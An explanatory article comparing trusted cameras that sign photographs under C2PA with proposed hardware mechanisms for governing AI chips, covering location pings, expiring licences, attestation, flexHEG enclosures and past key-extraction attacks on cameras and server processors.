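# What trusted cameras teach about governing AI chips through hardware

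## How does a camera vouch for a photograph, and why compare it with an AI chip?

A trusted camera is a camera or phone that attaches a digital signature to the photographs it takes. Anyone who later receives the file can use the signature to check what kind of device took the photograph and whether anyone has altered the image since. The device creates the signature with a secret number that it keeps in protected hardware. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google have built this into products using an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body co-founded by Microsoft. Apple released its own version in September 2026.

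Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would use a similar method with the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. An AI chip would sign statements about where it is, whether it has a current licence to run, or what work it has been doing, and a government agency would check those statements remotely. A feature of this kind, in the chip or in its server, is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Photographers already use signing cameras, so the problems with them are documented, and the question is which of those problems a chip would share.

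### One photograph, from the factory to the newsroom

Suppose a news photographer sends a picture of a collapsed bridge to a picture editor they have never met. The editor wants evidence that a camera took the picture and that nobody has doctored it. The evidence the camera can provide depends on work its maker did long before the picture was taken.

Vouching for a photograph begins with a pair of very large numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may have. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the signing key, but no publicly known method can recover the signing key from the public key in a practical amount of time. Whoever holds the signing key can sign as that device, so makers usually keep it in a secure enclave, a separate, protected part of a chip that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. The rest of the camera sends data to the enclave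 and gets a signature back.

Makers differ in how the key gets into the device. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, developed a prototype with Canon and the news agency Reuters in which the factory programmed a unique key into each camera, according to the lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*. Google's Pixel 10 phones generate their keys inside a security chip called the Titan M2, according to Lynch and Hanna (2025) in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. On the newest iPhones, the image sensor generates its own key when it first starts up on the production line, and Apple handles only the public half, as Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. When the key is generated inside the device, no factory database ever holds a copy that someone could steal.

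A public key is no use to the editor by itself, because anybody with a laptop can make a key pair and claim that it belongs to a Nikon. The editor also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a trusted authority, that a given key belongs to a given device or maker. The organisation that issues it, called a certificate authority, has much the same problem as the editor, because it is also far away from the device. Before it certifies a key, it needs reason to believe that the key is inside a genuine phone and not on a forger's computer.

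To solve this, Google has the phone's hardware sign a statement about the phone. According to Lynch and Hanna, the statement lets Google's certificate authority confirm that the Titan M2 chip created the key and that the phone started up securely into a certified version of Android. The authority can also check how recently the owner installed security patches and which app asked for the key. It issues a certificate only after these checks. An attestation is a signed statement that a device makes about itself or its data and that a distant party can check. Attestations depend on a root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that every later security check relies on. That first code checks the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it, up to the operating system.

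When the photographer presses the shutter, the sensor records the light and the camera's software turns the readings into an image file. The camera then computes a hash of the file, h = H(m), where m is the image data and H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, giving about 10^77 possible values. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Finding a second picture with the same hash would take on the order of 2^256 attempts by any publicly known method. The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the file, so a device that signs the hash has in effect signed the picture.

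The record that holds the hash usually sits inside the image file, so the hash cannot cover the whole file. Designers at first tended to list the ranges of bytes to include. C2PA's guidance reports a number of attacks on that approach, in which someone could alter the picture while keeping the hash valid by adding content outside the listed ranges. The standard now lists the parts to leave out and requires everything else to be hashed. A signature protects exactly what the designer chose to hash, and a forger will look first at whatever the designer left out.

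The hash then goes into a C2PA record called a manifest. A manifest is made up of assertions, which are labelled statements about when, where and how somebody made or changed the file. One assertion, which is compulsory, records whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing. If a new file has content, the assertion must also include a code for the kind of source, so that a camera's picture and an AI model's picture carry different codes. The Canon prototype also added the time from a server and the satellite-navigation position. The device hashes the assertions too, gathers their hashes into a short document called the claim, and passes the claim to the secure enclave for signing.

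The enclave computes a signature s = Sign(k, c), where c is the claim and k is the signing key. Anyone with the public key p can then run Verify(p, c, s), which returns yes or no. If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in its assertion. If they change the assertion to fit, it no longer matches the claim. If they also rewrite the claim, they need k to produce a new signature for it.

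The date needs separate support, because a camera's owner can set its clock to anything. Sony says this is why its cameras also record a time from a server. The general remedy is a time-stamping authority, an outside service that receives a hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. Lynch and Hanna point out that time-stamps also help after a certificate expires, because a later reader can confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. A camera without a connection cannot reach such a service. C2PA allows the photographer's software to add the time-stamp afterwards, but this proves only that the file existed by the time the stamp was added. The Pixel 10 can sign its own time-stamps offline for as long as it stays switched on, using a clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the one the user can set.

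An ordinary time-stamp establishes only the latest time a picture could have been taken, but Apple's design also establishes the earliest. *Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026) describes how the phone requests a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the most recent one. The phone embeds that token in the signed data. Nobody could have had the token before Apple's server issued it, so the signature must have been made after that. After the exposure, the phone requests a second token, so the photograph was taken between the times on the two tokens. If the phone is offline, the interval is longer, because the first token may be hours old and the phone can't get the second until it reconnects.

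At the newsroom, the editor's software is the verifier. It hashes the image again, compares the result with the hash in the record, and checks the signature on the claim against the public key in the camera's certificate. Next it checks who signed the certificate. Often the signer is an intermediate authority whose own certificate comes from a higher one, so the software follows the chain up until it reaches a name on a list it already trusts. C2PA's official Trust List dates from version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's published policy can join it. The software also compares dates and should check that nobody has withdrawn the certificate.

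The trust list matters as much as the mathematics of the signature. Sony provides a free default certificate for its cameras but warns that it does not guarantee the validity of the C2PA signature. Customers who need that guarantee must get a certificate that leads to a trust list. A camera with the default certificate can produce a mathematically correct signature that an editor has no reason to trust.

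If the editor then crops the picture, its bytes change and the old hash no longer matches, so the software cannot tell an honest crop from a forgery. Starling Lab calls this a core difficulty for news work, where cropping, colour correction and captions are routine. In C2PA, the editing program adds a new manifest with its own hash and signature. This manifest lists the edits and identifies the original photograph as its parent, so the reader gets a short history with a signature at each step. The Canon and Reuters system also wrote each edit to a public ledger.

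### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone or something with access to a particular signing key signed these exact bytes. The editor wants to conclude that a bridge has collapsed, but that requires several more premises that checking the file can't establish.

To conclude that the photographer's camera signed the picture, the editor has to assume that the key never left that camera's secure enclave. To conclude that the pixels came from the camera's sensor, the editor must also assume that nobody tampered with the software or wiring between the sensor and the enclave. Lynch and Hanna write that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and so on their owner keeping up with patches. Even if the camera and its software work perfectly, they record only the light that reached the camera, so the editor must still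 assume that the lens was pointing at a bridge and not at a high-quality screen showing one.

Sony makes a modest attempt at the last of these. Some of its cameras record depth along with the image, so that a verifier can check whether the subject was three-dimensional, and the company acknowledges that "a digital signature alone cannot confirm authenticity". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of the field, makes a similar general point: validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Microsoft has promoted the standard from the start, so it is notable that its own researchers say this. The same limit applies to everything else in the record. If a photographer enters the wrong town in the caption and the software signs it, the record will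 still validate.

Young and colleagues also doubt that a conventional offline camera can support high-confidence results, and they regard secure enclaves in the device as essential. The doubt is strongest for cameras that sign in ordinary software. It is weaker for a phone with a security chip, but it remains, because the enclave protects the key yet signs whatever the software sends it. C2PA has responded by grading its signers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that an assurance level indicates how much confidence to place in the claims a product signs reflecting its intended behaviour. To get a level, the maker must document how the product generates and stores keys and how it guards against misuse. Young and colleagues report that, with version 2.3 of the standard, the levels apply to signing certificates, so verification software can tell a well-defended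 signer from a poorly defended one. They leave open how to show that difference to an ordinary reader.

The signature still makes it harder to pass off a fake as a camera original. Instead of just using an image editor or an AI model, a forger has to defeat a particular piece of hardware or the software around it, or stage a false scene in front of a real camera. Judging how much harder this is requires evidence from actual attacks.

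### Cameras and phones that sign, at the end of 2026

Signing arrived first in professional cameras, where photographers often still have to request it. The news article *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025) reported that some Leica models came with the feature ready to use, while Nikon and Sony had so far offered theirs only to news agencies. The same article describes Sony's PXW-Z300 as the first video camera to record C2PA credentials. Sony's own instructions still require a licence and a certificate in addition to the camera.

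Nikon launched C2PA signing on the Z6III in August 2025, through a firmware update and a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators (Nikon, 2025). The photographer registers online, applies for a certificate and loads it onto the camera. Canon's prototype with Reuters ran on special firmware.

On the Pixel 10, Google's camera app attaches a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph without the user having to ask. The app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest level C2PA had defined as of September 2025. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google announced the same records for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

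Apple's Reference mode, by contrast, works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale in September 2026, and only if the owner opts in. Apple (2026) said in its press release that the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and that people in the European Union would at first be able to view reference images but not take them. Apple chose to build the feature outside C2PA. The sensor itself signs the raw pixels, and the phone's secure enclave signs a few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. The phone stores the result as what Apple calls a secure digital negative.

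A negative has to be developed before anyone can view it. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers designed so that Apple cannot read the data on them. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the enclave belong to the same phone, and turn the raw data into a JPEG. Apple then signs the JPEG with a combination of two algorithms, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers. This scheme needs no chain of manifests for an edited photograph, because the viewer can compare the edited version side by side with the reference image.

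The viewer therefore receives Apple's signature, not the phone's. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, quotes the company's reason: a photographer in a conflict zone should not have to give up anonymity to prove that a picture is real. Google protects anonymity by using each key for only one photograph, so that nobody can link two pictures by their keys. The drawback of Apple's solution is that the viewer must trust a cloud service as well as a sensor. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, reproduces Apple's reply that outside experts can examine the software that develops the picture.

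### The same problem with a chip in place of the camera

Without the lens, the arrangement is a general one. One party holds a device. Another party, somewhere else, wants to know a fact about the device's surroundings or about what it has been doing, and has no particular reason to trust the holder. So the device signs a statement of the fact, a certificate ties the signing key to a maker, and the distant party decides whether to believe it. The picture editor is in that position with the bridge. An official who wants to know whether a consignment of AI chips is still in the country named on its export licence would be in the same position. The parts correspond roughly like this:

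| Role | Trusted camera | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in question | The scene in front of the lens | The workload on the chip, or the place where it sits |
| Holder of the device | Camera owner | Chip owner, such as a data-centre company |
| Verifier | Newsroom | Regulator |
| Signed statement | C2PA record attached to a photograph | Report on location, licence or work |
| Maker whose hardware everyone relies on | Camera or phone company | Chip company |

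A phone such as the Pixel makes two kinds of statement, and both have counterparts in a chip. Before it gets a certificate, the phone attests to its own condition: which software it started, how recently the owner patched it, and where the key came from. A chip that reported its firmware or the program loaded onto it would be making much the same kind of statement. The photograph is a statement about the outside world, and so is a report of a chip's location. A chip cannot detect which country it is in, just as a camera cannot determine the true date unless somebody supplies it. Such facts require outside help, and Apple's pair of time tokens is one example. This help is harder to arrange for a chip, because the owner controls the building and the cables that carry any outside signal.

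A regulator with a valid signed report knows only that a certain key signed certain bytes. Like the editor, the regulator must also assume that the key is still inside the chip, that the firmware was intact, and that the chip's measurements matched the world outside. A report can pass every cryptographic check even if one of these assumptions is false.

Two rows of the table fit less well than the others. A camera owner usually wants the verifier to believe the picture. Photographers apply to Nikon for a certificate, or switch on Reference mode, because a signed picture is worth more to a client, and they can leave the feature off when it isn't. A chip owner under a licensing rule would not have that choice, and might profit from a false report.

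The verifiers also need to know different things. An editor needs to know that a genuine camera took the picture but often doesn't need to know which one, and Google and Apple have put considerable effort into hiding which device it was. A regulator counting chips needs to know exactly which chip signed each report. If chips signed as anonymously as the newest phones do, one chip in an approved building could supply the reports for a hundred that had gone elsewhere.

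## How would an AI chip vouch for its location or its work?

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, already builds much of what a chip would need to sign reports about itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), NVIDIA's H100 chip has keys fused into it at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware as it starts up, and can attest to its own state. NVIDIA designed these features for cloud data centres, where unrelated customers share machines. The governance proposals would use the features for a new purpose or surround them with new hardware. The simplest proposal is a timed message that existing chips could answer after a software update, while the most ambitious is a sealed enclosure that nobody has built yet.

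### Timing a reply to locate a chip

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) quotes an estimate of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, might, for example, license a shipment to Singapore and want to know a year later whether the chips are still there.

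Satellite navigation can't reliably show where a chip is, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The usual proposal is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a newly generated random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it at once. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Like the time token in Apple's cameras, the random number prevents anyone from preparing the signature in advance.

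The signal had to travel out and back, and nothing travels faster than light. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light does in a vacuum. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds another 150 km to the limit.

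Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away and the mainland is further, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both. A reply that takes 14 milliseconds could come from up to 2,100 km away, so the chip could be on Hainan, but it could also be in Singapore behind slow network equipment. Because an owner can add delay to the signal's minimum travel time, the test can show that a chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away.

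Every additional landmark gives another circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that software alone could do this, probably for less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari notes that the estimate assumed several dozen landmark servers. IAPS concedes that the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but argues that it is precise enough for export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. The method assumes that the key is still inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it.

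### Ping tests against inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ping tests with other ways of locating a chip, judging each by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods Tavenner lists are physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, by the networks a chip connects to, and by ping. Only physical inspections and ping tests met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. A video inspection depends on footage from the chip's owner, so the official who watches it, like a picture editor, has to judge whether someone else's images are genuine.

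To choose between the two methods that passed, CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping tests in any scenario. CSET also expects ping tests to scale better as more chips go into service. It calls the cost of a ping system feasible but "non-trivial", which is more guarded than the IAPS estimate. Because the ranking holds in every scenario, it probably doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption about prices. But it still comes from a model, and the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that estimates of smuggling are based on detected cases.

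CSET believes location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects a ping system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. A late reply is only a reason to send an inspector, so CSET recommends keeping physical inspections.

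The test also requires a record of where each chip should be. Without one, proof that a chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore is of little use. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, so CSET recommends that a single body keep track of every chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent operator certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. Companies could choose their own methods at first, and BIS could impose one after a trial period.

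### Licences that expire

A ping test gives the authorities information about a chip but doesn't stop it from working, wherever it is. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a signed, expiring licence to run at full performance. The authority signs the licence and the chip checks it, the reverse of a trusted camera, which signs images for a newsroom to check. The owner can fetch a licence and load it, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority.

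Ansari describes two versions. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal computing performance. RAND notes the similarity to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence. The researcher James Petrie has designed the other version at the circuit level. A small security block on the chip generates a random number, and the authority's signed licence must correspond to that number, so a licence can't be reused. The block checks the signature using a public key wired permanently into the chip. A valid licence gives the chip an allowance of computation, which shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off logic the chip needs to function.

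Petrie's block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies spread across an H100 would use at most 400 million of its 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, and having so many copies makes the scheme harder to disable. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be bigger. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting such circuits against electrical measurement and interference takes considerable extra area and design effort.

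A licence that expires on a fixed date needs a clock, but when a chip is cut off from the network, its clock is no more reliable than a camera's. Petrie's allowance avoids this problem by counting work instead of days. The chip needs only a public key to check a licence, so nothing inside it would help anyone issue false ones. A thief would instead want the authority's signing key, which could be used to license every chip that relies on it.

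According to Ansari, nobody has yet fabricated Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack. The main American bill on chip location would not require anything like it either, because one clause rules out any requirement for a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund quotes that clause in *The Chip Security Act*, a page that argues for the bill.

### Attesting to the software

Confidential computing can show more about a chip's work than a ping test, which reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, or a licence, which at most limits how much it computes. It runs a workload in hardware-protected memory and attests to the software that the machine loaded. NVIDIA sells this today as a privacy feature, so that a company can rent chips without exposing its data or model to the data centre's operator.

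The process resembles the one a Pixel phone goes through before it gets a certificate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it for a server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips NVIDIA sells for AI). The customer's software starts inside a protected virtual machine. The Intel processor measures the software as it loads, then signs the measurement, and each GPU adds a signed report. A remote verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the two manufacturers and that the measurements are the expected ones. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after these checks succeed. NVIDIA runs a service that verifies GPU reports, and Intel offers one that handles reports from H100 and newer B200 GPUs, singly or in groups. A regulator could therefore use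 a verifier other than NVIDIA, but it would still depend on the keys NVIDIA put in the chips.

A measurement of this kind is a fingerprint of a program. It helps only a verifier who already knows what the program with that fingerprint does. It does not by itself identify the data the program processes, so a developer could load an approved training program and feed it forbidden data. Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that detailed checks on a workload still require looking at the customer's code or data, although confidential computing is getting closer to removing that need.

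Protection slows the machine down. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown by running the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 chips. With well-configured software, protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when a finished model was answering requests. Training a model on all eight chips lost 10 to 13%. Badly chosen settings increased the loss to between 30 and 40%.

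Almost all of the slowdown comes from communication, and the calculations run at nearly full speed. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command that hands the GPU a piece of work. In a synthetic test with 181 such commands per step, sending them one by one made the step take 2.41 times as long as without protection. Bundling all the commands reduced that to 1.04 times. Bundling doesn't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

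A firm that serves customers could absorb a loss of 1 to 3%. But most of the hardware proposals concern training, where the developer would lose at least a tenth of an expensive cluster's output. The tests also leave out some of what a regulator would need to know. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure, did not time the attestation step, and did not measure traffic between servers.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. The tests two months later showed that it can support them within a single server. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips across many servers, so attesting to a whole run is a larger task than anything Asad and Grunseid tried.

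### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA also offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects signed reports from large numbers of chips. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the general release, a data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent sends power use, temperatures, errors and similar readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code. The agent only reads information and does not change the machine's configuration.

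The service also checks the integrity of the chips once a day or on request. The agent collects measurements from each GPU, signed with credentials on the chip that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust. NVIDIA's verification service compares them with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. Within Fleet Intelligence, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

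A pass is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip has the expected firmware and settings, but it is no evidence of what the chip is computing or where it is. TechInformed, drawing on a Reuters report, described an NVIDIA tool that would estimate the location of chips, starting with Blackwell, from the time they take to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. The announcement of the general release does not mention this timing check, although the dashboard can group machines by site.

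Fleet Intelligence shows that collecting signed reports from large numbers of chips is practical, but NVIDIA built it for owners who want the reports and presented it from the start as optional. A smuggler could choose not to install the software, so a regulator would need a rule requiring reports and a list of the chips that should send them.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A chip's owner can keep it for years in a private building and take it apart there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the British government research funding agency ARIA, proposes a design called flexHEG that is meant to withstand this even when the owner is a state. The design puts the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-responding enclosure. All data and instructions going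 to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.

The guarantee processor would observe the chip's traffic directly, unlike the secure enclave in most signing cameras, and could base its signed statements on what it observed. The closest camera equivalent is the newest iPhone, whose sensor signs its own pixels. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could also combine their records, so that thousands of chips jointly support one signed claim, such as that a developer trained a model with fewer than a stated number of arithmetic operations. A regulator or a rival government could check the claim without learning the exact number or anything about the model's design. Petrie and colleagues want the whole hardware system to be open source, since no government would rely on a rival's secret hardware.

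If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. Without that key, the chip could no longer sign anything a verifier would accept. A stricter setting would also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

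FlexHEG could incorporate the other three mechanisms. The guarantee processor could answer ping tests, attest to workloads and block large jobs that lack a current licence. It could also stop the chip from working unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. These restrictions are optional. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set the rules.

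Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't settle every question about use. For example, a company that runs a model to search for weaknesses in software does the same computation whether it intends to repair them or exploit them. They expect a high standard of physical security to take several years to develop. Early versions might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and protect the machine with locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to shield than thousands of scattered blocks but is also a single point of failure. According to Ansari, the published literature does not yet address how much routing all the chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip.

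### How long the hardware would take

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms and rates each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear way to build them. The mechanisms described here fall in the middle of the scale:

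| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Closest thing in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Ping test in software | Near-term | NVIDIA's planned location feature |
| Ping test with tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | None |
| Licensing enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Feature licensing on Intel processors |
| Attestation of AI workloads to a regulator | Requires R&D | Confidential computing, sold for privacy |
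| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Published designs |

Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The attestation rating seems the most likely to change, because it was based partly on the lack of support for several GPUs at once.

Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into the chip. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, the mechanisms would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

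Ansari compares this with an estimate of how long advanced chipmaking will stay concentrated in a few firms. That concentration gives governments leverage to insist on new features, and Ansari expects it to weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. At least half of the lead time is spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones, and faster design could do little to shorten that wait. A ping test in software avoids most of it, because owners can install the test on chips they already have.

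## Can the secret key be taken out of the device?

A ping test that runs on existing chips must rely on the keys already inside them. If an owner copies a chip's key onto another machine, that machine can answer the regulator from the approved building while the chip runs elsewhere. Camera makers faced the same problem years earlier, because anyone who buys a signing camera can examine it for as long as they like.

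### Canon in 2010 and Nikon in 2011

In 2002 Canon introduced its first kit for checking whether a photograph was original. The camera attached a short code, called Original Decision Data, to each picture, and customers such as the Associated Press could check the code with special software and a smart card. In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. It had keys for ten models. Canon's kit accepted the altered pictures as originals, according to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010). One of them showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon, Computerworld reported.

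Canon's code was a message authentication code, which is simpler than a modern signature. The same secret both creates the code and checks it, so anyone with the equipment to check a picture also has what they need to forge one. The secret therefore has to stay hidden in the checking equipment as well as in the camera.

In the second version of the system, every camera of a given model used the same key. The camera also mixed in its serial number, but this added no secrecy because the picture file contained that number. Sklyarov explained in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (2011) that the key for one model was enough to forge pictures from any camera of that model. This was a class break, a single discovery that defeats every device of a type. It also harmed honest photographers, whose genuine pictures now carried a code that a forger could reproduce.

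The third version, which arrived with the EOS 40D in 2007, gave every camera its own secret. Sklyarov found that the secret from one camera, with two identifying numbers, was still enough to forge pictures from any camera. The slides suggest this worked because the system took the camera's serial number from the picture file, and apparently nothing tied the extracted secret to that number. A separate key for each device does little to limit the damage from an extraction unless the verifier also checks that the key belongs to the device named in the record. Newer cameras use a certificate to show that it does.

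Nikon used better cryptography. Its cameras held a signing key and its checking software held only the public key, so the signing key could not be taken from the software. ElcomSoft extracted the signing key anyway, in April 2011, and published forged pictures that passed Nikon's check. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, wrote that this invalidated the signatures of all current Nikon models with image authentication, and listed nine of them. The fault was in how the camera handled the key, and ElcomSoft did not break the signature algorithm.

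Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) identified the underlying problem as the camera's need to keep a secret from its owner. Canon's system failed to do this despite a formal evaluation, recorded in Canon's *EOS Original Data Security System Security Target* (2007). Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing to fix the cameras it had already sold. For future models, he recommended a cryptoprocessor, a separate component that does the calculation without revealing the key. He also recommended blocking software from anyone but Canon. The block matters because someone who can make the cryptoprocessor use the key can benefit from it without seeing it.

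A hash chain can limit the damage from a stolen key. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-writing a paper fifteen years earlier that proposed one. Each record in the chain includes a hash of the record before it. If a verifier already holds a recent hash, a thief can't insert a forgery earlier in the sequence without causing a mismatch, but can still sign new pictures.

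Later designs follow much of Sklyarov's advice. The prototype described in Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* starts from a root of trust in the camera, and each camera in the Canon and Reuters work had its own key. The newest phones keep their keys in protected hardware, so extracting one may require attacking the chip itself. Tee and Happel mention focused ion beams, which can cut and rebuild a chip's circuits, and laser scanning microscopes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that such tools are getting cheaper. Chipmakers need many of the same techniques to find faults in their products, so nobody can simply keep the tools off the market.

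### Attestation keys from current servers

The servers that hold today's AI chips have far more advanced protection than a 2010 camera. In October 2025, however, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, they obtained attestation keys from current Intel server processors, including machines that Intel's checks still rated as fully trusted. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

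The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, without a key from a GPU. On a server that combines Intel and NVIDIA chips, the verifier relies on the processor's report as well as the GPU's. Using an Intel key, Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. If a regulator relied on such reports to learn what software a developer was running, a key taken from the processor would be enough to mislead the regulator, however well NVIDIA protected the GPU.

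Intel has indicated that it can't fix the weakness in existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions built into them, so the servers will have it for as long as they stay in use. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel's threat model, the list of attackers and attacks that a design is meant to resist, does not include someone who attaches equipment to the server. AMD takes the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

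### When the owner is the attacker

For a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, the exclusion is fairly reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance that an intruder would face at a Google data centre. An insider would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a working server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. The customer also has a contract with the provider, whose business depends on not stealing from its customers.

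Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The objection has some merit, since SecurityWeek describes the products as protection even against malicious insiders, and some insiders have physical access to the servers. But a regulator does not need to settle whether Intel promised too little or its customers expected too much, because the processors do not resist this attack in either case. Tee and Happel point out that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks either.

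Under a governance scheme, the people guarding the chips work for the party that the regulator wants to check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* contrasts this situation, in which the users may be the attackers, with most earlier work on chip security, which protects users from outsiders. Cameras are a closer precedent than cloud computing in this respect, since Canon and Nikon sold devices that had to resist tampering by the person holding them.

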